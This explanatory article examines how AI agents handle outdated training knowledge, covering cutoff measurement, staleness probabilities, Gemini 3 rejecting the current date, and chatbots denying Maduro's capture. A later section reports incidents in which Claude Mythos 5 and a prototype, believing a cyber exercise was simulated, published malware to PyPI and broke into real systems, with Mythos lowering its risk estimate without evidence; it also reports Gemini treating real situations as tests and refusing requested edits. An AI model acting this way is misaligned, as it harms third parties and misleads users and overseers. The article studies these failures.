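# How AI agents should act when their knowledge of the world is badly out of date

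## Why an agent's knowledge goes out of date

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching the web, running code or driving a car, as well as answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that learned from an enormous body of text and stopped learning on a particular date. The agent is used after that date, often long after, while laws change, companies merge, software drops old functions and people leave office. As a result, parts of the agent's world model become outdated. The world model is everything the agent assumes, stated or not, about how things are and how they work. Usually nothing indicates when a particular assumption stops being true.

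No developer can keep a model current to the hour, so some of what an agent assumes will always be out of date. The agent therefore has to decide when to go ahead, when to check, and when to stop. Checking everything would make it too slow to be useful, but if it never checks, it will eventually act on something false.

### How a model gets its knowledge

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer collects a very large amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in that text. The model picks up facts as a by-product of this training. If it has processed thousands of pages naming the president of a country, it will predict that name well and so can supply it when someone asks. Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant. Anthropic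 (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on a mix of public web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and then underwent "substantial post-training".

The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data. A model's stored knowledge is the information in its weights. Its context is the text available to it while it works, including instructions, search results and tool output. A web search adds fresh text to the context but doesn't change the weights, so the model starts the next task with the same old knowledge. Stored facts also lack reliable dates, and the model has to read or infer even the current year.

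Developers rarely keep training a released model on new text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: it is impractical for large models, and new material can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model's built-in knowledge therefore usually stays fixed until a new model replaces it.

### How old the knowledge is in use

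A model's knowledge is already some months out of date at release, because post-training and testing take time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, dates the release to 3 September, four months later. The gap was shorter for Claude Fable 5.1, which has a June 2026 cutoff and a 1 September release date on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Gemini 3 Pro was ten months behind at launch, based on the January 2025 cutoff on Google's *Gemini models* page and the model card date of 18 November 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for both Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2.

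A model's knowledge also ages during its months or years of service. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, by which time its knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. Its predecessor has a January 2026 cutoff and will stay available until at least June 2027, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026, twenty months after that cutoff, it wrote that it had not deprecated the 2.5 models and would serve them "until further notice", though only to people who had used them before. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a list from about June 2026, still included Claude Opus 3, which has a cutoff of August 2023.

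Eighteen months is therefore an ordinary age for a working agent's knowledge. This assumes that published cutoff dates are accurate, and many models don't have one. Jozefiak (2026), in *How stale is your AI?*, found a published cutoff for only 10 of 20 current models, although Google's model card does give a date for one of the other ten, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Stated and actual cutoffs

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can be quite wrong to assume a model knows everything up to a single cutoff date and nothing after it. The paper distinguishes the reported cutoff, which the developer announces, from the effective cutoff, which is defined separately for each source as the date of the version that the model fits best.

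To find which month's Wikipedia each model had learned best, "Dated Data" measured the model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the best-learned month is the one with the lowest perplexity. For RedPajamas, an open model, that month was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

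Because the training data was public, Cheng and colleagues could look for causes, and they found two. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and even a new crawl contains many old pages, including years-old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers also run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so the data ends up with many old versions of an article and one current copy. In RedPajamas, more than 80% of the Wikipedia text was from before 2023.

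One comparison comes close to a controlled test of this account. The Pile, an older training dataset, deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it fit the March 2020 versions of its pages most closely. When the researchers tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the best fit moved to an earlier date. The models in the study are old, and perplexity shows which version of a page a model predicts best, not exactly which fact it will give in an answer. But the mechanism does not depend on the size of the model, and Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) points out that people can check it only when the training data is open. Most agents run on closed models, whose cutoffs outsiders have to measure from the models' answers.

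Pęzik and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered in advance, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. Each model under test could answer or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers from 0 to 2, agreeing well with two human graders. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for dates where the average score dropped abruptly. They also asked each model what its cutoff was.

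| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |

The developer's stated cutoff date is fairly accurate for Grok 4, but GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ended about ten months before the date OpenAI gives. Asking the model for its own cutoff date is less reliable. Four of these five models gave a date well before the developer's, and GPT-OSS-120B was off by almost three years.

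The double drops need more caution. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that they may reflect separate phases of training, with thinner coverage in the later one. That is possible, but in their full results, models from nine different developers all drop in the second half of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed phase in the same two weeks. The cause seems more likely to be something about the questions or the web text that all of them use. The final drops vary considerably between models and are more convincing.

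A developer has now provided better evidence that one model can have several cutoffs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the cutoff as March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may be "limited to January 2025". The card does not list these domains. The same warning appears in August's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) but not in July's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, although 3.7 builds on 3.6 and has the same headline cutoff. Anthropic handles the problem by publishing two dates, one for the end of the training data and one for the period through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are July 2025 and February 2025. Such a lag is expected because people keep writing about any given month for years, and a model trained soon afterwards gets only the small amount written by then.

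An agent's outdated answers look just like its current ones. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model answered from outdated and less protective US standards, did not mention that the European Union had made exactly that level its limit in February 2024, and expressed no doubt about whether its information was current. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur, but the question didn't mention a date or recent news, and an agent with a search tool may never search when asked a question like that.

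### Notes, observations and unfamiliar places

What an agent learned in training, what it saved in notes and what it observed recently can all go out of date. Suppose an agent orders parts for a repair shop. Its training gave it some idea of which manufacturers exist and what import duty applies to their parts. In March it saved a note that a certain supplier delivers within two days, and this morning it saw four pumps in stock on the supplier's website. By the time it places the order, the duty may have changed, the supplier may have closed its local warehouse, and another customer may have bought the pumps. The agent would then hold three stale assumptions, which are beliefs that were true when it learned or recorded them but no longer are.

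An agent's knowledge from training, its saved notes and its observations from earlier in a task age at different speeds and call for different checks. Knowledge from training goes out of date over months and years, and the agent can only guess how old a particular piece is. A saved note can show when it was written, if the agent or its developer included the date. An observation from earlier in the same task may be minutes old, and the agent can often repeat it with almost no effort. But the agent can easily overlook that the observation may be out of date, because it appears in the context as if it described the present.

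The shop may also use a stock system that someone built in-house and that no web page describes. The agent's knowledge of this system is missing rather than old, so a later training cutoff would not help, and the number of months since the cutoff does not measure the agent's risk of error. The agent will assume that the system works like similar ones, and some of those assumptions were never true of it. If the agent does learn the system's rules and somebody then changes them, the problem becomes drift, which is change in an environment after an agent was trained for it or learned its rules.

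### How quickly facts decay

For knowledge that was once correct, a simple formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose a fact changes at an average rate of r times per year, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance that it survives a short stretch of time dt is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying the chances for all the short stretches in t years gives e^(−rt), so the probability that the fact is stale after t years is

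P(stale) = 1 − e^(−rt)

If a fact changes once a decade on average (r = 0.1) and the agent's knowledge is eighteen months old (t = 1.5), then rt = 0.15 and the probability that the fact has changed is about 14%. Most people would act on a fact that is 86% likely to hold, at least if little depended on it.

But agents carry out plans, which depend on many facts at once. If a plan needs 20 such facts, and they change independently, the chance that all of them still hold is e^(−0.15 × 20) = e^(−3), or about 5%. So even when an agent is right to trust each fact on its own, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is out of date.

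Treating facts as independent is a simplification, because many change together. A new version of a software library can alter a dozen functions at once, and an election can replace a whole cabinet. If all 20 facts changed together or not at all, the chance that the plan contains a stale one would fall back to 14%. Real plans lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The expected number of stale facts is 2.8 in both cases, but bundling concentrates them in fewer plans. Bundling also means that one stale fact is evidence of others, so an agent that finds a renamed function should become suspicious of everything else it remembers about that library.

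Using a single rate is also a simplification. The boiling point of water has an r of practically zero, a hotel price might have one in the hundreds, and the holder of an elected office tends to change on a schedule the agent could look up. The value of t is also uncertain, because it should be measured from the effective cutoff for the subject. For Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, t is about half a year in some domains and twenty months in others. With r = 0.1 and 20 independent facts, the chance of at least one stale fact is 63% in the first case and 96% in the second, and the model card does not specify which case applies. Saved notes go out of date in the same way, with t measured from the day they were written.

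### What the agent has to do

An agent with outdated knowledge has to do four things, and incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested each of them. First, it has to notice that something has changed, or may have changed. Sometimes there is a cue, such as today's date in the context, an error message, or a search result that contradicts the agent's existing knowledge. There was no cue in the blood lead example, so the agent would have had to recognise unprompted that exposure limits get revised.

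The agent then has to lower its confidence by roughly the right amount. The standard is calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Doubting everything equally is also poor calibration, because some facts, such as the boiling point of water, have not changed.

An agent has to hold off acting on any knowledge that may be out of date. Abstention, which means declining to answer or act when confidence is too low, works best when it is narrow. For example, an agent in a repair shop can keep drafting an order without sending the payment. How much doubt should stop the agent depends on how harmful a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

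Finally, the agent has to get information by looking something up, running a harmless test or asking a person. Each of these takes time or somebody's attention, so the agent needs the other three abilities to decide when they are worth doing.

Doing well on one of these does not guarantee doing well on the others. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last measured drop, which is close to ideal, but it also declined 29% of questions from the period it knew best. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 6% of questions from its own best period, but it still answered about two-thirds of questions from the period after its knowledge ran out, where its average score was 0.19 out of 2.

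## Gemini 3 refuses to believe the year is 2025

The simplest remedy for an agent that doesn't know the date is to tell it, but this didn't work when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work, tried it on Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. He had early access to the model a day before its release. According to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, which follows a report by TechCrunch, he told the model that the date was 17 November 2025. It replied that the year was 2024 and that he must be tricking it.

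Karpathy then tried to prove that the year was 2025. In a post on X, which *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces, he describes showing the model articles, images, Wikipedia entries and Google Image Search results from "the future". The model dismissed all of it as AI-generated. As evidence, it listed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia pages and tiny details in the thumbnails.

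He eventually noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and immediately accepted that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes the reply, which included an apology and the line "My internal clock was wrong." The model also gave 2024 as the end of its training data, slightly before its actual cutoff of January 2025.

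The model had a fair reason to believe the search results after discounting the articles Karpathy pasted in. A user can forge an article, and people who test chatbots do feed them false claims, but Karpathy had no control over what the search tool returned.

On its own, the incident is weak evidence about the product Google released. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with a stale system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If that prompt gave a date in 2024, it and the model's training data would both have contradicted Karpathy, which makes the model's refusal to believe him less surprising.

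### Doubts that the user doesn't see

That excuse doesn't apply to a case that Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, reported on the forum LessWrong that same month. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* summarises the report. Blair was using the released model, and its system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while thinking, before it answers, the model treated that date as being in the future. It therefore classed Blair's nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario", and GPT-5 as a model that did not exist. It then returned its editing suggestions without mentioning any of this.

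Three months later, Jeff Kaufman (2026) found the same problem when he asked Gemini 3 Pro some everyday questions and read its traces, as described in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. (Google shows users a lightly summarised version of the traces, so the wording may not be exactly the model's.) When he asked who led the Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its trace treated the search results as "alternate reality or satire" because of their 2026 dates. When he asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation. When he asked about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it.

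In that last case, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that it was being tested. Search had ended the argument with Karpathy, but here the model took the search results, like the date, as a sign that the whole situation was artificial.

Kaufman reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after wasting a lot of time and text. That may understate the problem. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model concluded in its reasoning trace that he wanted a forecast written as current news. If a search comes back empty, a model following that plan will present its predictions as fact.

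The fault also interferes with ordinary work. In a January 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul described showing the model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model assumed the date was a bug, tried to fix it, and would not make the changes raoul had asked for. Another user suggested stating the date in the prompt, which may help, although Blair's and Kaufman's prompts already did.

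Gemini 2.5 also refused to believe the date. In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user gives the model documents from early 2025 and tells it that the date is 31 March 2025. It answers that the date is 20 June 2024 and claims to have verified this against live news sites. A 2026 forum post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes an agent in Google's coding tool that made up web links and then explained that 2026 had not happened yet. The post doesn't name the Gemini version, and it is unclear whether Gemini 4 still has the problem.

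### What year a model should expect

A model without a clock or a search tool can still work out roughly when it is running. It only has to remember that developers release models some months after the training cutoff and that people then use them for a year or more. Call the gap between cutoff and release g and the time in service L. If any moment of the service life is as likely as any other, the average moment of use comes halfway through it, so

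expected date = cutoff + g + L/2

If the gap between cutoff and release is 6 months and the service life is 12, the model should expect to be running, on average, 12 months after its cutoff. With a cutoff at the end of January 2025, it would be in use from August 2025 to July 2026. Five of those twelve months are in 2025 and seven are in 2026, so before reading the prompt, the model should give 2025 a probability of about 42%, 2026 about 58%, and 2024 0%.

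Gemini 3 Pro was released ten months after its training data ended. Assuming a year of service, the expected date during use is the end of May 2026. The date Karpathy gave the model was about as early as any member of the public could have given. Even if the model relied on its impression that its data ended in 2024, adding a normal gap between data and release would have produced an estimate of mid-2025.

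The formula is crude, and correcting it can move the estimated date later or earlier. Service lives vary, and long-lived models account for more of the use. If half of all models serve for 6 months and half for 18, the average service life is 12 months, but three quarters of use is of the long-lived models. The average time since release is then ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 3 = 7.5 months instead of 6. A model's estimate of its own cutoff also tends to be too early, which is another reason to guess later. But developers run models heavily in training and testing before release, and users may switch to newer models well before the old one retires, which are reasons to guess earlier. None of these corrections can put the date before the cutoff.

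Gemini's disbelief was a mistake in reasoning, not just a gap in knowledge, because it started with too low a probability that 2024 was over. Suppose Karpathy's articles were a hundred times more likely to exist if 2024 was over than if it wasn't. A model that starts by giving "2024 is over" one chance in ten thousand will end up at about 1% after seeing them, and will sensibly keep looking for signs of forgery. If it starts at even odds, the same articles will take it to 99%. Gemini's scrutiny of thumbnails would have been reasonable if its starting estimate had been right.

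The model also should not have found the articles suspicious for describing events it had no record of, since every genuine article about events after its cutoff does that. A model that treats unfamiliar news as a sign of fiction will reject the truth more firmly the longer it is in use.

### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) may help explain why a model can be given the right date and still treat it as the future. The paper measures which year models treat as the present in two quite different ways.

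The first measure uses verb tense. A model will continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and it should prefer "will" or "is" after "In 2045 there". The researchers varied the year from 1950 to 2050 and, for each year, separately added up the probabilities of the past forms (was, were) and of the present and future forms (is, are, will). The *associative year* is the first year in which the past forms are less likely than the others. On average, these five words took up over 90% of the probability, so the measure leaves out few likely continuations.

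The second is the *declarative year*, the model's average answer to ten prompts that ask for the year, such as a request to write a story that starts with the current year.

In 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, the associative year fell on average within 0.85 years, or about 10 months, of the training cutoff. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years on the same models. RedPajama's actual cutoff was June 2023, but perplexity placed it in mid-2019 and the associative year was 2021. A finer version of the test, with a month in the sentence, gave January 2023. Its average error was about 9 months, but more than half of the total error came from one model that was off by five years.

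The associative year was earlier than the cutoff year for eight of the 13 models, the same for four, and a year later for one. So the grammar of these models places the present at the cutoff or somewhat before it, and the years when people will use them count as the future.

### Where each year comes from

The associative year forms during pretraining. Ai2 pretrained its open model OLMo 2 in two stages, first on a large set of general web text and then on a smaller set of selected material. The associative year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second in the 1-billion-parameter version, and it moved from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion version. Because the training data is public, van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often phrases like "In 2019 there was" occurred in each stage. The year at which the tense flipped in those counts also moved later, from 2020 to 2024. Training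 after these two stages barely changed the associative year.

Base models hardly have a declarative year. After pretraining, the small OLMo 2's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning (the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations), its answer to every prompt was 2023, with about ten times the confidence.

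The researchers did two further training runs to separate the possible causes. In one, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model still answered consistently, but its answer was now 2021. In the other, they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, and the model's answer shifted with them. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model to answer consistently, and the years in the fine-tuning data largely determine the answer.

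The two years also seem to depend on different mechanisms inside the model. For verb tense, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the position of the year in the sentence. When they copied it from a sentence about 1960 into one about 2045, the predicted verb changed to match 1960. This resembles how models recall facts. For the declarative year, the parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording of the question, and the researchers found no mechanism common to all the wordings.

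### Moving one year without the other

Developers commonly put today's date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this and two other methods on the small OLMo 2 model, using target years between 1900 and 2250.

| Method | Declarative year correct | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the prompt, after fine-tuning with such prompts | 94.6% of 351 years | 1.7% |
| Year in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% of 351 years | 1.4% |
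| Fine-tuning on data with shifted years | 7 of 8 years | 1 of 8 |
| Editing the weights for the stated year | 8 of 8 years | 0 of 8 |
| Editing the weights for the link between year and tense | 0 of 8 years | 5 of 8 |

A line in the prompt changes the model's answers, especially if fine-tuning included such lines, but barely affects the tense it uses. Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year to within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, but left it at 2022 when the target was 2223. Weight editing, which directly changes selected numbers in the network, was precise, but each edit moved only the year it was designed to move. The edit to the year–tense link came within six years of every target, but the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023.

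Most of the targets behind the 1.7% success rate were years that no one will need a model to believe in, such as 1900 or 2250. With a year in the prompt, the associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have succeeded. A rate of 1.7% is six targets, so the method worked about half the time within the range that matters in practice. The model would probably have settled on some of those six years anyway. But with 2029 in the prompt, the associative year did move to 2029, six years past the cutoff. An error of a year or two, like Gemini's, may be easier to correct than it appears from the 1.7% figure.

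Larger models did better, though unevenly. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the right declarative year every time and the right associative year for 53% of targets, far more than the prompt's range could have allowed in OLMo 2. Google's open Gemma 3 models are probably the closest relatives of Gemini in the study. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 99% on the declarative year and 31% on the associative year, but the 27-billion-parameter version scored only 30% and 26%.

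### How far this explains Gemini

Blair's and Kaufman's traces look much like what these results would predict. The model could repeat the date in its prompt and even agree to use it, while everything else it had learned put that date in the future. Calling the present a scenario is one way to reconcile the prompt's date with what the model had learned.

But nobody has measured Gemini's associative year or shown that it causes the disbelief. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and they measured the models' choice of verb. They did not check whether a model with an old associative year is more likely to reject a news article or suspect it is being tested.

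A harder problem for this explanation is that Kaufman, who also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at work, singled out Gemini. If every language model's grammar stops near its cutoff, all of them should be prone to the same disbelief. Something in how Google trained Gemini probably adds to it. Blair guesses that Google trained the model on so many tests that it now sees them everywhere. A reader replying to the LessWrong copy of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that the disbelief is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A model that has learned to distrust strange claims in its context might also distrust real news. Both guesses are plausible, but the only evidence for either is the behaviour it is meant to explain.

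Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns of a related habit. The model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by saying that crabs are fictional. This is useful when the user is wrong, but it can also lead the model to reject a true report of a recent election, because that contradicts its training data too. The guide recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. This should work, but it also removes the doubt the model would need to catch a forgery.

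Gemini 3 was also unusually likely to give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer in 88% of the cases where it failed to give the right one, and declined in the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a wrong answer in 26% of such cases. A model that acts as if its knowledge were complete is unlikely to consider that it is missing a year of events, although this evidence too is only suggestive.

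Another reader of Kaufman's post proposed telling models during training that their knowledge will one day be months out of date, so search results will seem surprising, as they would to someone who had spent months in a cave. Some developers now write rules for how a model should treat events after its cutoff.

### "This must be a test"

A model that sees something surprising has some reason to suspect a test, because much of its training takes place in artificial environments and evaluators do invent people, companies and events. A search could refute the theory that the user forged the evidence, since forgery would explain only what the user pastes in. But a test could also include the search tool, the clock and the system prompt, so no ordinary observation counts against the theory that the model is being tested, and none should count as much support for it. For example, a model running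 in 2026 would see a 2026 date whether or not it was in a realistic test set in that year.

The mistake does little harm while the model is only answering questions, but it did much more in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise against a made-up company. It had been told in its instructions that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

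Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Unlike Gemini, it had been told that it was in a simulation, so the suspicion was plausible, but the date was no evidence for it.

A second model, an internal research prototype, jumped to a similar conclusion during another exercise that accidentally had internet access. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) considering whether the internet was real and whether the test was running in a "future-dated" sealed replica, and decided that it was in a replica. It then broke into strangers' systems and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company.

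Anthropic at first attributed these incidents mostly to a false but somewhat excusable belief. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that account and described the reasoning as biased towards carrying on with the task. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real and 72% as simulated, and had ignored the question for the rest. Only the copies were asked directly, but that difference doesn't easily explain the 72%. In the prototype's long deliberation, 66% of the evidence was judged real when shown separately, compared with 31% during the run.

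So the models could read the evidence correctly when they had no stake in the answer. An agent that decides its surroundings are fake could therefore check by showing the surprising item to a fresh copy of itself that hasn't started the task. This might also have helped with Karpathy's articles, though less, because a fresh copy of Gemini 3 would start with the same wrong idea of the year.

Knowing the correct date would probably not have stopped Mythos 5. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model admitted the possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It gave up its plan to publish on the real registry only when the tool output included a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. The date seems to have been one of several convenient reasons to continue rather than the cause. Anthropic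 also concluded that it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from what the model wrote, and the same caution applies to Gemini's traces.

An agent can decide what to do without settling whether it is in a test. In one replay, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, citing a "simulated clock" among its reasons. Even if that estimate is right, the odds against the target being real are only 19 to 1, so the attack is a mistake if attacking a real company is more than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good. Harming strangers' systems surely is that bad. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite the 5% chance, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% without any new evidence.

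Some LessWrong readers joked that a model which always expects a test will always behave well. That depends on what it thinks the test rewards. A model that expects someone to grade its conduct may behave well. But Mythos 5 was in an exercise that rewarded breaking in, and its belief that nothing was real removed the main reason to stop.

Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% is hard to interpret because the simulation doesn't test whether these models would recognise the real internet if they reached it.

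## Chatbots are asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Gemini 3 dismissed evidence a user had shown it. On 3 January 2026, two other chatbots denied a major news event that a quick search would have confirmed. Early that Saturday, the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours after the attack (Fortune, 2026).

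The same day, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the capture in a question that treated it as fact. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes two of the answers in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that any sensational claims the user had seen were probably misinformation or hypothetical. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's Gemini did not make this mistake.

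Both wrong answers went well beyond "I don't know". Perplexity made a claim about what credible outlets were reporting, and they were reporting the opposite. It also said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", which was true but irrelevant to what happened in January.

### The decision not to search

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's training data doesn't include events after its cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how the group asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was the decision whether to search, rather than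 old training data.

A search takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't run one for every question. Routing software decides when to search, using signals from the question and its context, and the companies don't disclose how it works. It can fail when the model wrongly rates its stored knowledge as good enough. This error is hard to remove because the model makes that assessment using the same stored knowledge. If the model has high confidence that nobody has captured Maduro, it has no reason to search.

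Perplexity's explanation was different but has a similar problem. Its spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that Perplexity used less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data. Shocking news often looks like a hoax at first, so a system that puts less effort into suspected hoaxes will check less when a question is about a major, unexpected event.

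Either a patch or increased news coverage could explain the better answer in the retest. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the failure and thought OpenAI had already patched it, and by 5 January there was also much more coverage for a search to find. Neither explanation would mean that the training cutoff caused the original failure.

A test by the Indian news site Republic World further complicates the Tow Center's account. *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), also from 5 January, reports that Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT also drew on news articles and social media posts, but treated the reports as speculative. When later asked whether the capture was legal, it called the event fictitious and stated that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president. So ChatGPT could find the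 right articles and still not accept them as true, as Gemini 3 did with some of its search results.

Republic World attributes these answers to GPT-5.2's cutoff of August 2025. That can't be the whole explanation, since Trump had been president for seven months by then. The mistake fits much better with the September 2024 cutoff of the version Wired used, so an older model may have written some of the answers.

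### Who is responsible

Wired advised users to remember that chatbots are "likely to be stuck in the past". The Tow Center objects that this makes users responsible for routing decisions they can't see or control. It also notes that OpenAI's advertising promises ChatGPT will choose when to search based on the question, and Perplexity's promises that its content comes from the web "in real time". The Tow Center considers it a product defect if such a feature fails to start on a plain question about current events.

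Marcus blames the technology. He thinks language models are tied to the time of their training and lack a world model they can revise, so companies keep fixing failures one at a time by hand while new ones appear.

The Tow Center has the better argument. Claude and Gemini are also built on language models, and they handled the same question well on the same day, so the failure was avoidable. Wired is right that people should be careful with chatbots and breaking news. But while a training cutoff explains why a model doesn't know about an event, it doesn't excuse a confident denial, which would have been a mistake even without a search tool.

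### How sure a chatbot could have been

The reason is easiest to see with some illustrative odds. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that before reading the question, the model assigns a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, to the United States having captured Maduro. Then a user asks about the capture as if it had happened. People ask such questions far more often after a real event, though some ask about invented events to test a chatbot or because a hoax has fooled them. If the question is 500 times more likely when the capture is real than when it isn't, the odds become 500 to 999, and the probability rises to 500/1,499, or about 33%.

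The model then searches and finds reports from several news organisations that have their own reporters. If such reports are 1,000 times more likely when the capture is real than when it isn't, the odds that it is real become 500,000 to 999, a probability of about 99.8%.

| What the model has to go on | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a real capture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.1% |
| The user's question | 500 | 33% |
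| The question, then independent news reports | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| The question, then many copies of one unconfirmed story | 5 | 71% |
| The question, then a search that finds nothing | 1/100 | 0.5% |

The model should not have flatly denied the capture at any stage. When it had only the user's word, a denial would be false one time in three, and after the news reports a denial would almost always be false. It should not have simply believed the user either, because in this example two out of three such claims are untrue. Without a search tool, the model should have said that it had no record of a capture, that its information ended in September 2024, and that it could not rule out a capture since then. With a search tool, it should have searched, because the result would have greatly raised or lowered the probability of a capture.

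The conclusion doesn't depend much on the starting figure. If the starting probability were ten times lower, the user's word would raise the probability of a capture to only about 5%, but the news reports would still raise it to 98%. The factor of 500 matters more. The probability that there had been no capture would be 99% only if the question were about ten times likelier after a real capture than without one. That ratio seems far too low for the overnight seizure of a head of state, which a huge number of people would ask about.

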